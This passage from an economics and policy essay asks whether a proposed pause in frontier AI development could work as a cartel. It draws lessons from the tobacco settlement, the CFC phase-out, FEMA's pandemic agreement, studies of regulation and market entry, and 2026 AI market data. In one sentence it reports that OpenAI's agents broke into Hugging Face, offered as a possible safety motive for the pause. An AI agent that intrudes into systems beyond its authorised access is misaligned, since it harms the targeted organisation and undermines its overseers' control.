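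Existing small companies got better terms if they joined quickly. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief*, a company that joined within 90 days paid nothing on sales up to the higher of its 1998 sales and 125 percent of its 1997 sales. A company that had sold 10 million packs in each of those years could sell 12.5 million without paying, but would owe the full charge on every pack after that. The exemption helped small companies survive, but it gave them less reason to cut prices and grow. An exemption for small AI developers that ended at a fixed number of users would create the same problem.

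According to figures quoted by the Cato Institute, small manufacturers' market share still rose from about 1 percent in 1997 to nearly 4 percent, and some sold packs for $1 when the big brands averaged more than $3. Most states later amended their escrow laws to end refunds that had let manufacturers selling in only a few states recover much of their money. Viscusi and Hersch found no evident change in the industry's concentration. The settlement does not seem to have increased the major companies' share, but it may have helped them keep it while they raised prices.

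The states also gained a reason to protect the companies. By 2005, states had raised about $16 billion by selling investors the right to future settlement payments. In 2003, a $10.2 billion verdict against Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, threatened its next payment to the states. Bonds backed by the settlement payments lost 20 percent of their value, and California cancelled a planned sale. A higher court later overturned the verdict. Only 3.5 percent of the money that states allocated between 2000 and 2005 went to tobacco control.

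Higher prices served one of the settlement's aims, because people smoke less when cigarettes cost more. Bulow and Klemperer cite estimates that a 10 percent price increase reduces sales by about 4 percent. If companies that sold 100 packs at $2 raised the price to $2.20, they would sell 96 packs and take in $211 instead of $200. A cartel and public health campaigners could therefore both want the same price increase.

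The tobacco settlement did not distinguish between dangerous and harmless products. Viscusi and Hersch point out that a company selling a completely safe cigarette would have had to pay the same charge. A pause that stopped every developer regardless of its test results would have the same flaw.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common in refrigerators and foams until scientists discovered that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required them to halve production of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carried out the US cuts through tradable allowances, according to its *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. In 1990, Congress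 required a complete phase-out.

Governments set this limit, but they divided it in a way that still favoured incumbents. The EPA gave allowances to companies that had made or imported the chemicals in a base year, so a newcomer that wanted to make CFCs had to buy allowances from an existing firm. Members of the German coal cartel had built extra capacity to win larger quotas, but CFC producers could not raise their 1986 output to win larger allowances, because that first base year had already ended. The EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) required them to report their 1986 figures within 30 days. A growth limit for AI labs could likewise use a base date from before the companies began discussing it.

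Free allowances can be very valuable. Suppose a company makes a chemical for 60 cents a pound and sells 100 pounds at 70 cents a pound, earning $10. A quota then limits it to 50 pounds, and buyers who still need the chemical bid the price up to $2.10 a pound. The company now earns $75.

The EPA foresaw this windfall. In August 1988, its officials estimated that price rises could bring CFC producers $7.2 billion in extra profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. They also feared that producers would stall to keep collecting it, and proposed fees or other rules to recover the money. Hembra (1989) told a Senate subcommittee that lawyers at the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, had examined whether the EPA had the authority to do this.

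Congress soon added a tax, set at $1.37 a pound in 1990, which the Institute for Local Self-Reliance puts at about twice the price of the product. In the example, that tax would reduce the company's profit from $75 to $6.50. The company could not simply raise its price to cover the tax, because buyers wanted only 50 pounds at $2.10 and would buy less at a higher price. The tax would keep the quota's environmental benefit and move most of the windfall to the government. By 1996 the rate had risen to $4.90 a pound, which made using CFCs increasingly unattractive.

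The $7.2 billion was a forecast that assumed no fees or tax, so it doesn't show what producers actually earned. The environmental result is much clearer. In 2023, a UN-backed scientific panel reported that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned ozone-depleting substances. It expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040.

Companies could still compete to replace CFCs. A newcomer with a suitable substitute did not need a CFC allowance, and the tax made its product more attractive, although the EPA reviewed the safety of substitutes. Under the tobacco settlement, by contrast, even a harmless cigarette would have carried the charge. The closest equivalent in AI would be to let developers continue if their models passed the safety tests, including developers with no past market share.

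### Medical supplies during COVID-19

In August 2020, after hospitals ran short of masks and other supplies, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published *Voluntary Agreement, Manufacture and Distribution of Critical Healthcare Resources*, which let competing companies coordinate production and distribution during a pandemic. FreightWaves' *FEMA launches 5-year supply chain plan for pandemic preparedness* explains that companies could share information and act together in ways that antitrust law would normally prohibit.

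FEMA wrote the agreement after a public meeting and 34 public comments. It acted under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence in court but sets rules for oversight and record keeping. Before the agreement took effect, the Attorney General found that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose.

FEMA then had to approve a separate plan for each kind of work. It set out the first, on protective equipment such as masks, in December 2020, almost seven months after opening the proposal to public comment (FEMA, 2020). That was still the only plan in operation in January 2021. In May, FEMA announced four more, including plans for test kits and drugs (FEMA, 2021).

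No official finding of abuse is known, but there also appears to be no published estimate of the agreement's effect on prices, market shares or entry, so its record is only somewhat reassuring. Companies that wanted to fix prices would have had to do so in meetings that officials supervised, but they also had little time to coordinate before the worst early shortages passed.

The purpose of the agreement probably made abuse easier to notice. FEMA wanted more masks to reach the right hospitals, so a proposal to make fewer would have looked suspicious. The purpose of a pause agreement is to do less, so a proposal to hold back a product would not stand out.

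### What made some arrangements better than others

| Arrangement | Who set the terms | Did the public goal require selling less? | Position of newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry codes, 1933–35 | Mostly the industries, with hurried government review | No | Had to follow the existing firms' code |
| Tobacco settlement, 1998 | Major companies and state attorneys general | Yes | Paid about as much per pack as the major companies |
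| CFC phase-out | Governments | Yes | Had to buy CFC allowances, but could sell substitutes |
| COVID-19 agreement | FEMA, after consulting companies and the public | No | No special barrier known |

The worst abuse came where companies wrote their own rules and officials had little time to read them. More public officials helped negotiate the tobacco settlement, but their states would collect more if the companies kept selling cigarettes at high prices. The EPA could check its target in pounds, and it treated the producers' windfall as a problem before the limits had taken full effect.

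That history is a reason to worry about letting frontier developers draft a pause agreement for a busy agency to approve. An official who receives a 200-page agreement during an emergency may be able to check whether it mentions safety, but not whether every threshold in it serves safety. Public hearings and presidential approval may not be enough of a safeguard, since the industry codes required the president's signature and had public hearings too.

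Incumbents can nevertheless profit from an arrangement that achieves its public goal. Cigarette companies could earn more per pack while people smoked less, and a CFC producer could earn more while doing less damage to the ozone layer. Defenders of a pause would still need to explain why the labs should keep the extra profit.

A tax could take some of the labs' gain without ending a slowdown. In the earlier example of four equal labs, a joint slowdown raises each lab's profit from 5 to 15. If the government charged each lab 8 per period, each would still earn 7, and the public would receive 32. This tax would be harder to design than the one on CFCs, because the government could measure CFCs in pounds but would have to estimate how much each lab would have spent on development without the agreement. The government would also need to avoid the states' mistake of relying on the money, since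 it might be slow to end the pause if it expected 32 every period.

Protecting labs from newcomers is harder to justify than letting them profit from a pause. The CFC phase-out shows that a government can limit a dangerous product without charging everyone who sells a safer one. If labs claim that a pause would fail unless every newcomer stopped too, they should have to show how a newcomer that passed the same tests would add to the danger.

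### How AI differs, and how little four cases prove

AI moves much faster than any of these industries did. The original CFC treaty gave countries until 1998 to halve production, and FEMA took almost seven months to go from a proposal to its first plan. Amodei feared in September that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could arrive within 6 to 12 months. A government that took as long as FEMA might approve a pause only after the danger it was meant to prevent had arrived. AI's speed also makes a mistake more harmful to competition. A steel company that could not build a furnace under the industry codes, which lasted less than two years, might still catch up later, but an AI challenger held back that long could miss several generations of models.

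Foreign rivals are also harder to include in an AI pause. States could charge companies for imported cigarettes sold locally, and the CFC rules covered imports as well as US production. The United States could keep a foreign lab's paid service off the US market, but it could not stop that lab from training a model abroad or easily stop Americans from downloading one. This would make a US-only pause less effective for safety and limit how much US labs could gain by withholding better models, since some of their customers could switch to foreign ones.

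The harm from AI is much less certain than the harm from ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists could estimate how much ozone a pound of each chemical would destroy, and Congress taxed each one in proportion. Nobody can yet say how much an extra month of training raises the chance of catastrophe, so a regulator would have difficulty telling whether a limit was too weak or stricter than safety required.

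The four cases can't show which safeguards work. The CFC phase-out and the industry codes differed in who set the limit, whether substitutes existed, whether the government taxed the windfall, how many countries took part and how easily anyone could measure the harm. Any of these differences, alone or together, could explain why the phase-out succeeded and the codes went badly. All four cases are American, and two are famous largely because of how they ended. A study of fifty less famous arrangements might find that industry-written rules usually do little harm, or that windfall taxes usually fail.

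The industry codes show that government approval does not prevent companies from acting as a cartel, and the CFC phase-out shows that limits which favour incumbents can still protect the public. Single cases like these can disprove sweeping claims, but they don't show how often either outcome would occur if governments approved a pause in AI.

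## Studies of how safety and privacy rules affect entry

Economists have studied what happened to firms after governments introduced rules on workplace safety, pollution and privacy. Most found that small firms or newcomers lost ground, at least for a while. Few measured whether customers ended up worse off.

### Cotton dust and share prices

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limits on cotton dust, which can give textile workers a lung disease called byssinosis. Mills had to pay for better ventilation and equipment. If the rule hurt some mills much more than others, the less affected mills might have gained from it, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts.

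One way to find out is an event study, which compares the change in a firm's share price with the change expected from the rest of the stock market. Suppose the market's rise in the month of an important ruling would usually lift a mill's shares by 2 percent, but they rise by 5 percent. The researcher attributes the extra 3 percentage points to the ruling.

Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, applied this method to OSHA's cotton dust standard. *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) reports that Maloney and McCormick examined the monthly returns of 14 textile firms over a year, around the time the standard took effect in 1980. Shares in both cotton and synthetic-fibre firms did better than the market would predict, so investors seemed to expect the firms to profit from the standard despite the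 cost of complying.

Four years later, Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, found almost the opposite. They used daily share prices to study 17 events in the history of the rule. No single event had a statistically significant effect, but their best estimate of the combined effect was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value. Larger cotton firms had no advantage. Unrelated news is less likely to distort results based on daily prices than on monthly ones, so the later study is probably more reliable. Neither study convincingly shows that incumbents profited from the cotton dust rule.

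Even if the firms had profited, they need not have done so at their rivals' expense. Feroz and colleagues cite other economists who argue that the rule pushed mills to buy modern machines, which also cut their costs. They also compared firms' revenue with their costs and assets from 1974 to 1991, and found that textile and clothing firms became more efficient after 1981 and that small firms bore more of the burden. But the number of firms had been falling since before the rule, and those that lasted until 1991 were probably the most resilient.

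Share prices also can't show whether workers' lungs improved. *Cotton dust regulation* concludes that they did, at a cost much lower than expected but still far above most estimates of what the improvement was worth.

### Pollution rules and small plants

Pashigian's *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* (1983), a summary of a study he published in full the next year, reports clearer signs of harm to small competitors. He compared the 20 US manufacturing industries that spent the most on pollution control relative to output with the 20 that spent the least and with a wider sample of 220.

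Congress passed its main clean air and clean water laws in 1970 and 1972. Between 1972 and 1977, the number of plants in the 20 high-cost industries fell by 5.9 percent, even though the value of their output grew faster than in the other groups. The number of plants had risen by 9.3 percent between 1963 and 1967, before the laws. Small plants' share of the market in these industries grew from 25 percent in 1958 to about 30 percent in 1972, then fell back to 25 percent by 1977. In the low-cost industries, small plants gained market share between 1972 and 1977.

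Energy prices also jumped in the 1970s, and OSHA began inspecting factories. After accounting for both changes and for the growth of each industry's market, Pashigian estimated that small plants' market share in 1977 would have been about 32 percent without environmental rules, 7 points higher than it actually was.

Pashigian's results are good evidence that the rules favoured large plants over small ones, but weaker evidence about companies, because the number of companies in the high-cost industries had already been falling during the 1960s. Pashigian also didn't measure whether the surviving plants earned more or charged more. Part of the damage may have come from the EPA holding new plants to stricter standards than existing ones, a feature that lawmakers could have left out.

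*Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas 1985, published as an article in 1987) examines who profited from regulation. It distinguishes rules that cost some firms more to obey from rules that officials enforce more strictly against some firms. OSHA inspected small firms more intensively per worker in the mid-1970s, but that difference had almost disappeared by 1978.

Using data on manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978, Bartel and Thomas estimated that OSHA and EPA rules reduced profits on average. They then let the effect vary with an industry's plant size, union coverage and concentration in the Northeast and Midwest. The rules seemed to raise profits in heavily unionised industries and in those concentrated in these regions. Unionised plants were often safer already, so complying would have cost them less than it cost non-union plants.

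Plant size mattered less. Bartel and Thomas estimated that the rules lowered profits even in industries with the largest plants, though by less than half as much as in industries with the smallest. Workers' pay rose in industries with large plants, so employees may have taken some of what their companies gained. Bartel and Thomas thought their profit data were poor and trusted the wage results more.

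They used industry-wide averages, so they could not detect large firms taking business from small ones in the same industry. They also had to use fines to represent the cost of complying with OSHA rules, but a careless industry can pay heavy fines while spending little on safety. They called regulation "predatory" but conceded that their case was incomplete because they had not tested whether the rules' costs to society exceeded their benefits.

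### Cement plants that nobody built

*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) is the most detailed study of entry. Cement is heavy and expensive to ship, so producers compete mostly within their own region, and a typical US region has only about four of them. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required existing cement plants to get operating permits. Anyone building a new plant also had to pay for extra environmental certification, which industry sources expected to cost $5 million to $10 million per plant.

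The EPA took 12 years to set final limits on the newly regulated pollutants, so the amendments hardly changed the cost of making cement in the meantime. Ryan could therefore study the cost of entering the industry separately from the cost of operating in it.

Ryan had no records of what it cost to enter the industry, so he inferred it from firms' behaviour between 1980 and 1999. If a new plant would earn its owner $100 million and almost nobody builds one, entering must usually cost more than $100 million. There were 15 entries before 1990 and 4 after. He estimated that the average cost of entry rose by 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million.

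He then simulated a regional market with two incumbents and two firms that might enter, over 200 periods. All four firms were active in about 132 of those periods under the old entry costs and in 78 under the new ones. With the new costs, cement was about 2 percent more expensive, and customers were $63 million worse off over the life of the market. The largest incumbent was $33 million better off, well above the cost of a permit for its existing plant, which was at most about $10 million by the industry's own estimate.

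The incumbents gained only because they were already in the market. When Ryan simulated a market that started with no firms, the firms that entered made less profit under the new rules because they had to pay the higher entry cost.

These estimates are uncertain. The standard error on the largest incumbent's gain is $19 million, so its true gain could be close to zero. The estimated rise in entry costs is at least four times the $5 million to $10 million that the industry expected certification to add. Ryan's estimate may include costs that the industry overlooked, but something else that discouraged new plants after 1990 could explain part of the rise.

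Ryan estimated that customers and producers nationwide together lost at least $810 million. He did not count the benefits of cleaner air, which could be larger than that loss.

### Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how firms use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a firm's worldwide revenue. It is a closer comparison for AI regulation than cement regulation is, because it applies to fast-moving software businesses, many of them very small.

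Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the suppliers that websites hire to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. They repeatedly checked more than 27,000 websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers on average. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated.

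By the end of the year both figures had returned to their earlier levels. Only advertising, the area regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. The harm to small suppliers may wear off, but websites may instead have learned that they could ignore parts of the law, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020. The market had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison. For that reason, they consider the first-week result the most reliable.

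They had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether websites paid more. But their study suggests how a rule could hurt small firms without charging them anything. A website that fears a fine may drop a small supplier because a large one looks legally safer. Banks and hospitals could treat AI developers the same way. If a few labs sign a safety accord and accept outside audits, a cautious bank might refuse to buy from a lab that has not signed, even if that lab's models are just as safe.

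In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger effect. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47 percent.

The missing apps included many that people would have used. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as steeply as the total number of new apps. Developers can't reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of new apps also prevents many successful ones. Janßen and colleagues modeled what users want and when developers enter, and estimated that users would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps.

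Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) soon offered another explanation. In December 2017 Google had announced that it would remove outdated apps, something it had never done on that scale. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store on a single day in March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple's app store, subject to the same law, had no comparable drop. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, only slightly more than before.

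This seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. A clear-out of old apps does not explain the fall in new ones as easily, but Google had also changed how it reviewed apps and ranked them in searches. If those changes discouraged some developers, the estimate of a 32 percent loss is also too high, because it depends on how far entry fell.

A 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues gives some evidence that does not depend on counting apps. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers point to a real effect, though probably a much smaller one than the app count suggests. The figures may be too low, because the survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

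### Fewer firms do not always mean worse-off customers

Only two of these studies, one by Ryan and one by Janßen and colleagues, estimated customers' losses, and both used models to do so. Bartel and Thomas measured profits and wages, Pashigian counted plants, and Johnson and colleagues counted links between websites and suppliers. None of the studies subtracted the benefits of cleaner air, safer work or more privacy, so none can show that a rule did more harm than good.

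Sometimes customers gain from a rule because it drives firms out. Suppose ten companies each offer a medical device that costs $700 to make. Five of the devices are worth $1,000 to a patient and five are worth $200, but doctors can't tell which is which. A device picked at random is worth $600 on average, so nobody will pay $700 for one. The government then requires a test that reveals the good devices, but it is so expensive that only two companies take it. If they sell good devices for $850, each patient who buys one is $150 better off, although eight companies have gone.

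Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) studied this trade-off for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold narrowed arteries open, in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. Manufacturers could sell a stent in Europe after much less clinical testing than the United States required. More testing costs manufacturers money and makes patients wait longer for new stents, but doctors learn from it which ones work. Grennan and Town estimated that the US requirements were close to the best balance, and that Europe would have gained from more testing.

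Their result, like Ryan's, relies on a model, and it concerns a product whose quality matters mainly to the person who receives it. A company choosing an AI model has an obvious use for test results showing how often the model makes mistakes or leaks confidential data. But like a chatbot subscriber, the company has little reason to pay for strangers' safety.

The stent study therefore supports requiring AI developers to test their models and publish the results. It gives much less support to a cap on how fast labs may improve their models, because buyers learn nothing from a cap about which models are good. A pause would have some of the benefit of testing if it began with a published test failure and ended when the model passed.

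### What carries over to AI

Every rule in these studies was compulsory, whereas a private pause agreement can't bind a challenger that refuses to sign. The studies become more relevant if a government makes the agreement's terms compulsory or if customers avoid developers that haven't signed.

In another respect, the studies may understate the risk that a pause agreement poses to competition. Government agencies wrote the cotton dust and pollution rules, often against the industry's wishes, but incumbents might write the terms of a pause themselves.

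Starting a frontier AI lab also costs far more than entering the cement industry. Suppose a new frontier lab needs $5 billion before it can sell anything, while a start-up that adapts somebody else's model needs $20 million. The table shows how much each firm's entry costs would rise from a $40 million certificate, roughly the increase Ryan estimated for cement, and from a six-month delay at 10 percent annual interest.

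| | New frontier lab | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry without the rule | $5 billion | $20 million |
| Added by a $40 million certificate | 0.8% | 200% |
| Added by a six-month delay | 5%, or $250 million | 5%, or $1 million |

The certificate would barely affect the frontier lab's decision, but it would ruin the start-up. Lawmakers could prevent that by applying the rule only to developers above a certain size. The GDPR gave app developers no such exemption. Delay is a bigger threat to the frontier lab, because it would cost six times as much as the certificate even before the lab lost any customers to established rivals. The length of a pause therefore probably matters more for competition at the frontier than the price of an audit.

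Few direct estimates exist of what AI laws cost developers, and no one appears to have published a measured figure for frontier developers. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" system worth €170,000, or roughly 4 percent of its value. It made this forecast years before the rules applied. The high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants, so the estimate is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay.

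Even an accurate estimate of compliance costs would leave out part of a rule's total cost. The EPA expected certification to cost a cement plant no more than $5 million. Ryan calculated that an estimate based on that figure would have missed at least $300 million of the total loss, because it left out what customers paid when new competitors did not enter the market.

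## What the AI market and the companies' conduct show

Frontier AI has few sellers, like the cement markets in Ryan's study, but AI companies take customers from one another much faster than cement companies do. Models that anyone can download are also only about three months behind the frontier.

The companies may want a slowdown to protect their profits (the cartel account) or because they fear what their models could do (the safety account). A fact helps decide between them only if it is more likely under one account than the other. Many of the facts people cite for or against the companies are about equally likely under both.

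### Large market shares that move quickly

The most detailed estimates of market share come from *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), a study by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. They cover what businesses pay to connect their own software to a model. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses records from Ramp, a company that handles business payments, to count how many US firms pay each developer, regardless of the amount.

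| | Share of business spending on model access, 2025 | The same, 2026 | Ramp's business customers that paid the developer, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% | 40.6% |
| Google | 21% | 9% | – |
| SpaceXAI | – | – | 6.3% |

OpenAI still leads among consumers, but Anthropic had higher third-quarter revenue, with $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

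Google lost more than half of its share of business spending within a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, just over a quarter of what it now takes in every three months. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October alone. That month, Meta released Muse Wonder, which *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) describes as Meta's first frontier model.

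Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now". He counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and welcomed the fact that they overtake one another on benchmarks every week.

The market looks highly concentrated by the usual measure. Antitrust agencies square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so even five equal labs would exceed the threshold, at 2,000. Menlo Ventures' market-share figures for 2026 give 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067, up from 2,770 a year earlier, and the small firms left out would add little.

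That score covers only one part of the market, and a high score matters less where a leader can lose its customers in a year. But both the number of labs and their habit of overtaking one another reassured Baasch. A pause agreement would suspend the overtaking, so his reason for leaving the market alone is also a reason to examine a pause closely.

### Falling prices and enormous bills

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol twenty-six days later. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results, cites OpenAI figures in which Sol matched Astra on a test of complex programming tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites an estimate that price cuts were worth about $600 million in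 Anthropic's third quarter.

Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, fell 21 percent in a month. The average also falls when customers switch to weaker models, so it is a less useful measure of the price of a given level of capability.

Much of this happened after 12 September, when the companies' leaders publicly agreed that development should slow. The price cuts are evidence against a cartel that had already fixed prices, since it would not cut them like this. But the labs could still have a deal limited to research, which would leave them free to compete on price.

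Frontier developers rarely disclose the cost of a single training run, but figures for their total costs are easier to find. Menlo Ventures put the industry's spending on model development at $102.5 billion a year, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

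Bills of that size give every lab a commercial reason to want a pause. OpenAI seems to have the strongest, since its operating loss reached $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Yet the proposal came from Anthropic, which had an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. If the labs were colluding to cut costs, OpenAI would have been more likely to propose a pause first.

Anthropic would also save less than the earlier four-lab example implies, because a lab that halves its research still has to pay for computing power it has already ordered, unless it can cancel. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, reports that the company told investors to expect investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". This makes it less likely that Anthropic would plan to slow down to save money. It doesn't make a plan to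 protect market share less likely, because a company with $800 billion of bills to pay badly needs to keep its customers.

### A lead of about three months

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. These open-weight models limit what other developers can charge.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December. He took the best open-weight model's score on a set of benchmarks and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased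 models, so the true gap could be longer. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used other measures and put the gap between open and closed models at about four months.

If the leading labs slowed to half speed while Moonshot continued at the leaders' old pace, Moonshot would gain half a month of progress on them every month and catch up in about six months. If the leaders stopped completely, it would catch up in about three. In practice it might take longer, because followers learn from the models that leaders release and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

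Moonshot and other Chinese developers would be among the biggest winners from a slowdown that did not cover them. Chinese models already receive 89 percent of what US businesses spend on open models, according to 岳's account of the Menlo Ventures figures. Any American lab that refused to sign would also gain. Many customers would benefit too, since open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models.

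Open models do 19 percent of businesses' AI work, measured in tokens, but earn only 4 percent of the money, so customers evidently pay much more for the best models. TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'* reports that Anthropic earned more from tokens in July than any competitor despite charging the highest prices. That premium depends on the leading labs staying ahead of open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that open models close enough to the frontier would be disastrous for the leading labs' margins, and Patience argues that such models can set prices without winning much of the market.

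This is the best market evidence against a simple cartel story. If a few American labs slowed down alone, they would soon be selling expensive models that were no better than cheap ones.

A cartel of the leaders, however, would try to bind the followers as well. Amodei wants both an understanding with China on safety and continued limits on AI chip exports to it. But leaders concerned about safety would also want to bind the followers, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. An offer to let a follower overtake the leaders if it passed the safety tests would be much stronger evidence of a safety motive, because a cartel would have no reason to make one. The closest example is the promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a safety-conscious rival, but OpenAI made it in 2018, before it had $10 billion a quarter at stake.

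### When leaders and laggards ask for a pause

A market leader that believes a rival is catching up has the most to gain from freezing everyone's position. Anthropic was ahead on revenue when Amodei proposed slowing down, but it was under pressure. Its revenue growth had fallen from about 140 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz writes that its models went through a rough patch in practical quality compared with its rivals'. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra eight days before Amodei's essay.

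Safety concerns would explain the timing just as well, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. An outsider can therefore infer almost nothing from the essay's date about why Amodei wrote it.

Companies that are behind can also have selfish reasons to support a pause. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he incorporated xAI the same month. A pause by the leading labs would have helped his new company catch up. But Musk has also warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, so his signature is consistent with either self-interest or concern about safety.

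What a company says about the form of a limit is better evidence than its support for slowing down:

| | Equal percentage limit on growth | Common ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A leader supports it | Serves its commercial interest | Goes against its commercial interest |
| A laggard supports it | Goes against its commercial interest | Serves its commercial interest |

When Musk posted "Dario is right", he did not endorse either a percentage limit or a ceiling. SpaceXAI is one of the fastest-growing sellers in the market, so a percentage limit would hurt it by holding back its growth. It would do much better under a ceiling.

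Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the rule applied to every lab, each would lose the same amount of time and the leader would keep its lead. If it applied only to the leading labs, a follower 93 days behind could close much of the gap while they waited. Anthropic's position on which labs must wait would therefore be better evidence of its motives than its position on the length of the wait.

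### Bills and their thresholds

Anthropic supported three state laws that require developers to be open about their safety procedures: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

In the crudest version of the cartel account, an incumbent wants rules that ruin small firms. Those thresholds exempt small firms, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts against that version. It counts for less against a subtler version, in which an incumbent wants rules that burden its serious challengers. A start-up with 20 employees was never going to take Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic loses nothing when the law exempts such a firm. The challengers that matter can afford a frontier training run, and they fall above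 the thresholds.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and proposes compulsory testing by outsiders for every model above some threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. A company with some of the most capable models would be among the first to risk having one blocked, though it could also pay for the tests more easily than a new lab could. The proposal fits the safety account a little better, because a company that wanted only an entry barrier could have asked for expensive paperwork without giving the government power to block its own products.

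The companies have also not always wanted the same laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, in 2024, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. If incumbents had a long-standing plan to use regulation to protect themselves from competition, they should have lobbied together.

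By mid-2026 the companies' positions had moved closer together, and Amodei wrote that he was encouraged to see other companies adopt positions Anthropic had held for years. They could have changed their minds because the danger was growing or because they had a growing need to protect their revenue. Either motive could also explain the companies' joint interest in an antitrust exemption.

### Commitments that cost something

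A company that slows down before its rivals do gives something up, so slowing down first is better evidence of what it believes than offering to slow down if they do.

In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would not pace its development unless the industry did. But on 30 November, Anthropic announced the 14-day wait and the delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run. Six weeks is 45 percent of its 93-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other work can continue during the delay, so the next model may reach customers less than six weeks late. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start the run sooner.

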